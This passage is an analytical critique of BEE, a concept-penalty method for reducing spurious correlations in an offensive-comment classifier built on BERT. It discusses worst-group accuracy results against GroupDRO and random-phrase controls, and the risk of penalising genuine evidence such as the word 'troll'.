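$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}(b) = \frac{\text{margin}(b)^2}{4}$$

A phrase with the same published score as *hypocrisy* has a margin of 4.68 and a penalty of about 5.5, while the penalty for *spite* is 0.02. Training therefore penalizes the phrases at the top of the list most, and the penalty falls to zero when the classifier gives "offensive" and "non-offensive" equal scores for a phrase.

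The table compares BEE's concepts with random phrases that passed the same filters. GroupDRO, an existing method, gives more weight to the groups where a classifier does worst.

| Training | Comments: worst group | Comments: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 49.9% | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| GroupDRO | 18.7% | 50.2% | 38.9% | 8.1% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 19.1% | 50.8% | 46.6% | 9.4% |
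| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 31.3% | 57.5% | 57.9% | 10.4% |

GroupDRO didn't help because it can't give more weight to groups that are missing from the training data. BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy on comments by 12.7 points, while random concepts raised it by 0.5. The variation between runs was at most 1.6 points, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.8-point gain on CelebA could easily be noise.

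The random concepts are an important control because any penalty changes how the weights develop, which alone might make a classifier more robust. On Waterbirds, random concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Without this control, a reader might have credited BEE with the full 14.7-point gain.

The control isn't perfectly matched. BEE selects phrases with large margins, so its phrases probably produced a much stronger penalty than the random ones. A fairer comparison would increase the strength for random phrases until both penalties started at the same size. A list of words ranked by PMI would also be a useful comparison. The experiment shows that BEE's list is better than an arbitrary one for this purpose, but not that ranking phrases by weights is better than ranking them by counts.

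The repaired classifier is also still poor. Its accuracy in the worst group is 31.3%, while random guessing would give about 50% in every group. Because the restricted data required new lists, the gain doesn't show that penalising the seven published "offensive" phrases would improve the original classifier.

### Penalising real evidence

If the listed phrases beat random ones, they matter to the classifier, but that doesn't show the classifier should ignore them. In the invented comment about the mayor and the bus lane, for example, the word *troll* decided the label. If a penalty removed that word's influence, the classifier would miss the insult.

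The harm could spread to words that aren't on the list. A probe can't change its embeddings, so it can reduce its response to *troll* only by changing the class weights, which affects every comment in proportion to its similarity to *troll*. Comments that call someone a clown or a liar might also lose part of their margin. Full fine-tuning instead lets BERT learn to treat the same word differently in different contexts.

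Păduraru and colleagues report only average and worst-group accuracy for BEE, so their experiment can't reveal this kind of damage. A classifier could improve on both measures while missing more insults in a group that was not the worst. They acknowledge that removing a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations often lowers its average accuracy. In their experiment the average rose, but ordinary training had left it at about 50%, so the classifier had less accuracy to lose than one that already works well.

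A person should therefore read the list before anyone uses it for training. *Hypocrisy* is reasonable to penalize if insertion tests show that it causes false alarms, but *troll* probably should not be penalized. For a doubtful word, a developer can train one classifier with the penalty and one without, then count the insults each misses and the harmless comments each flags.
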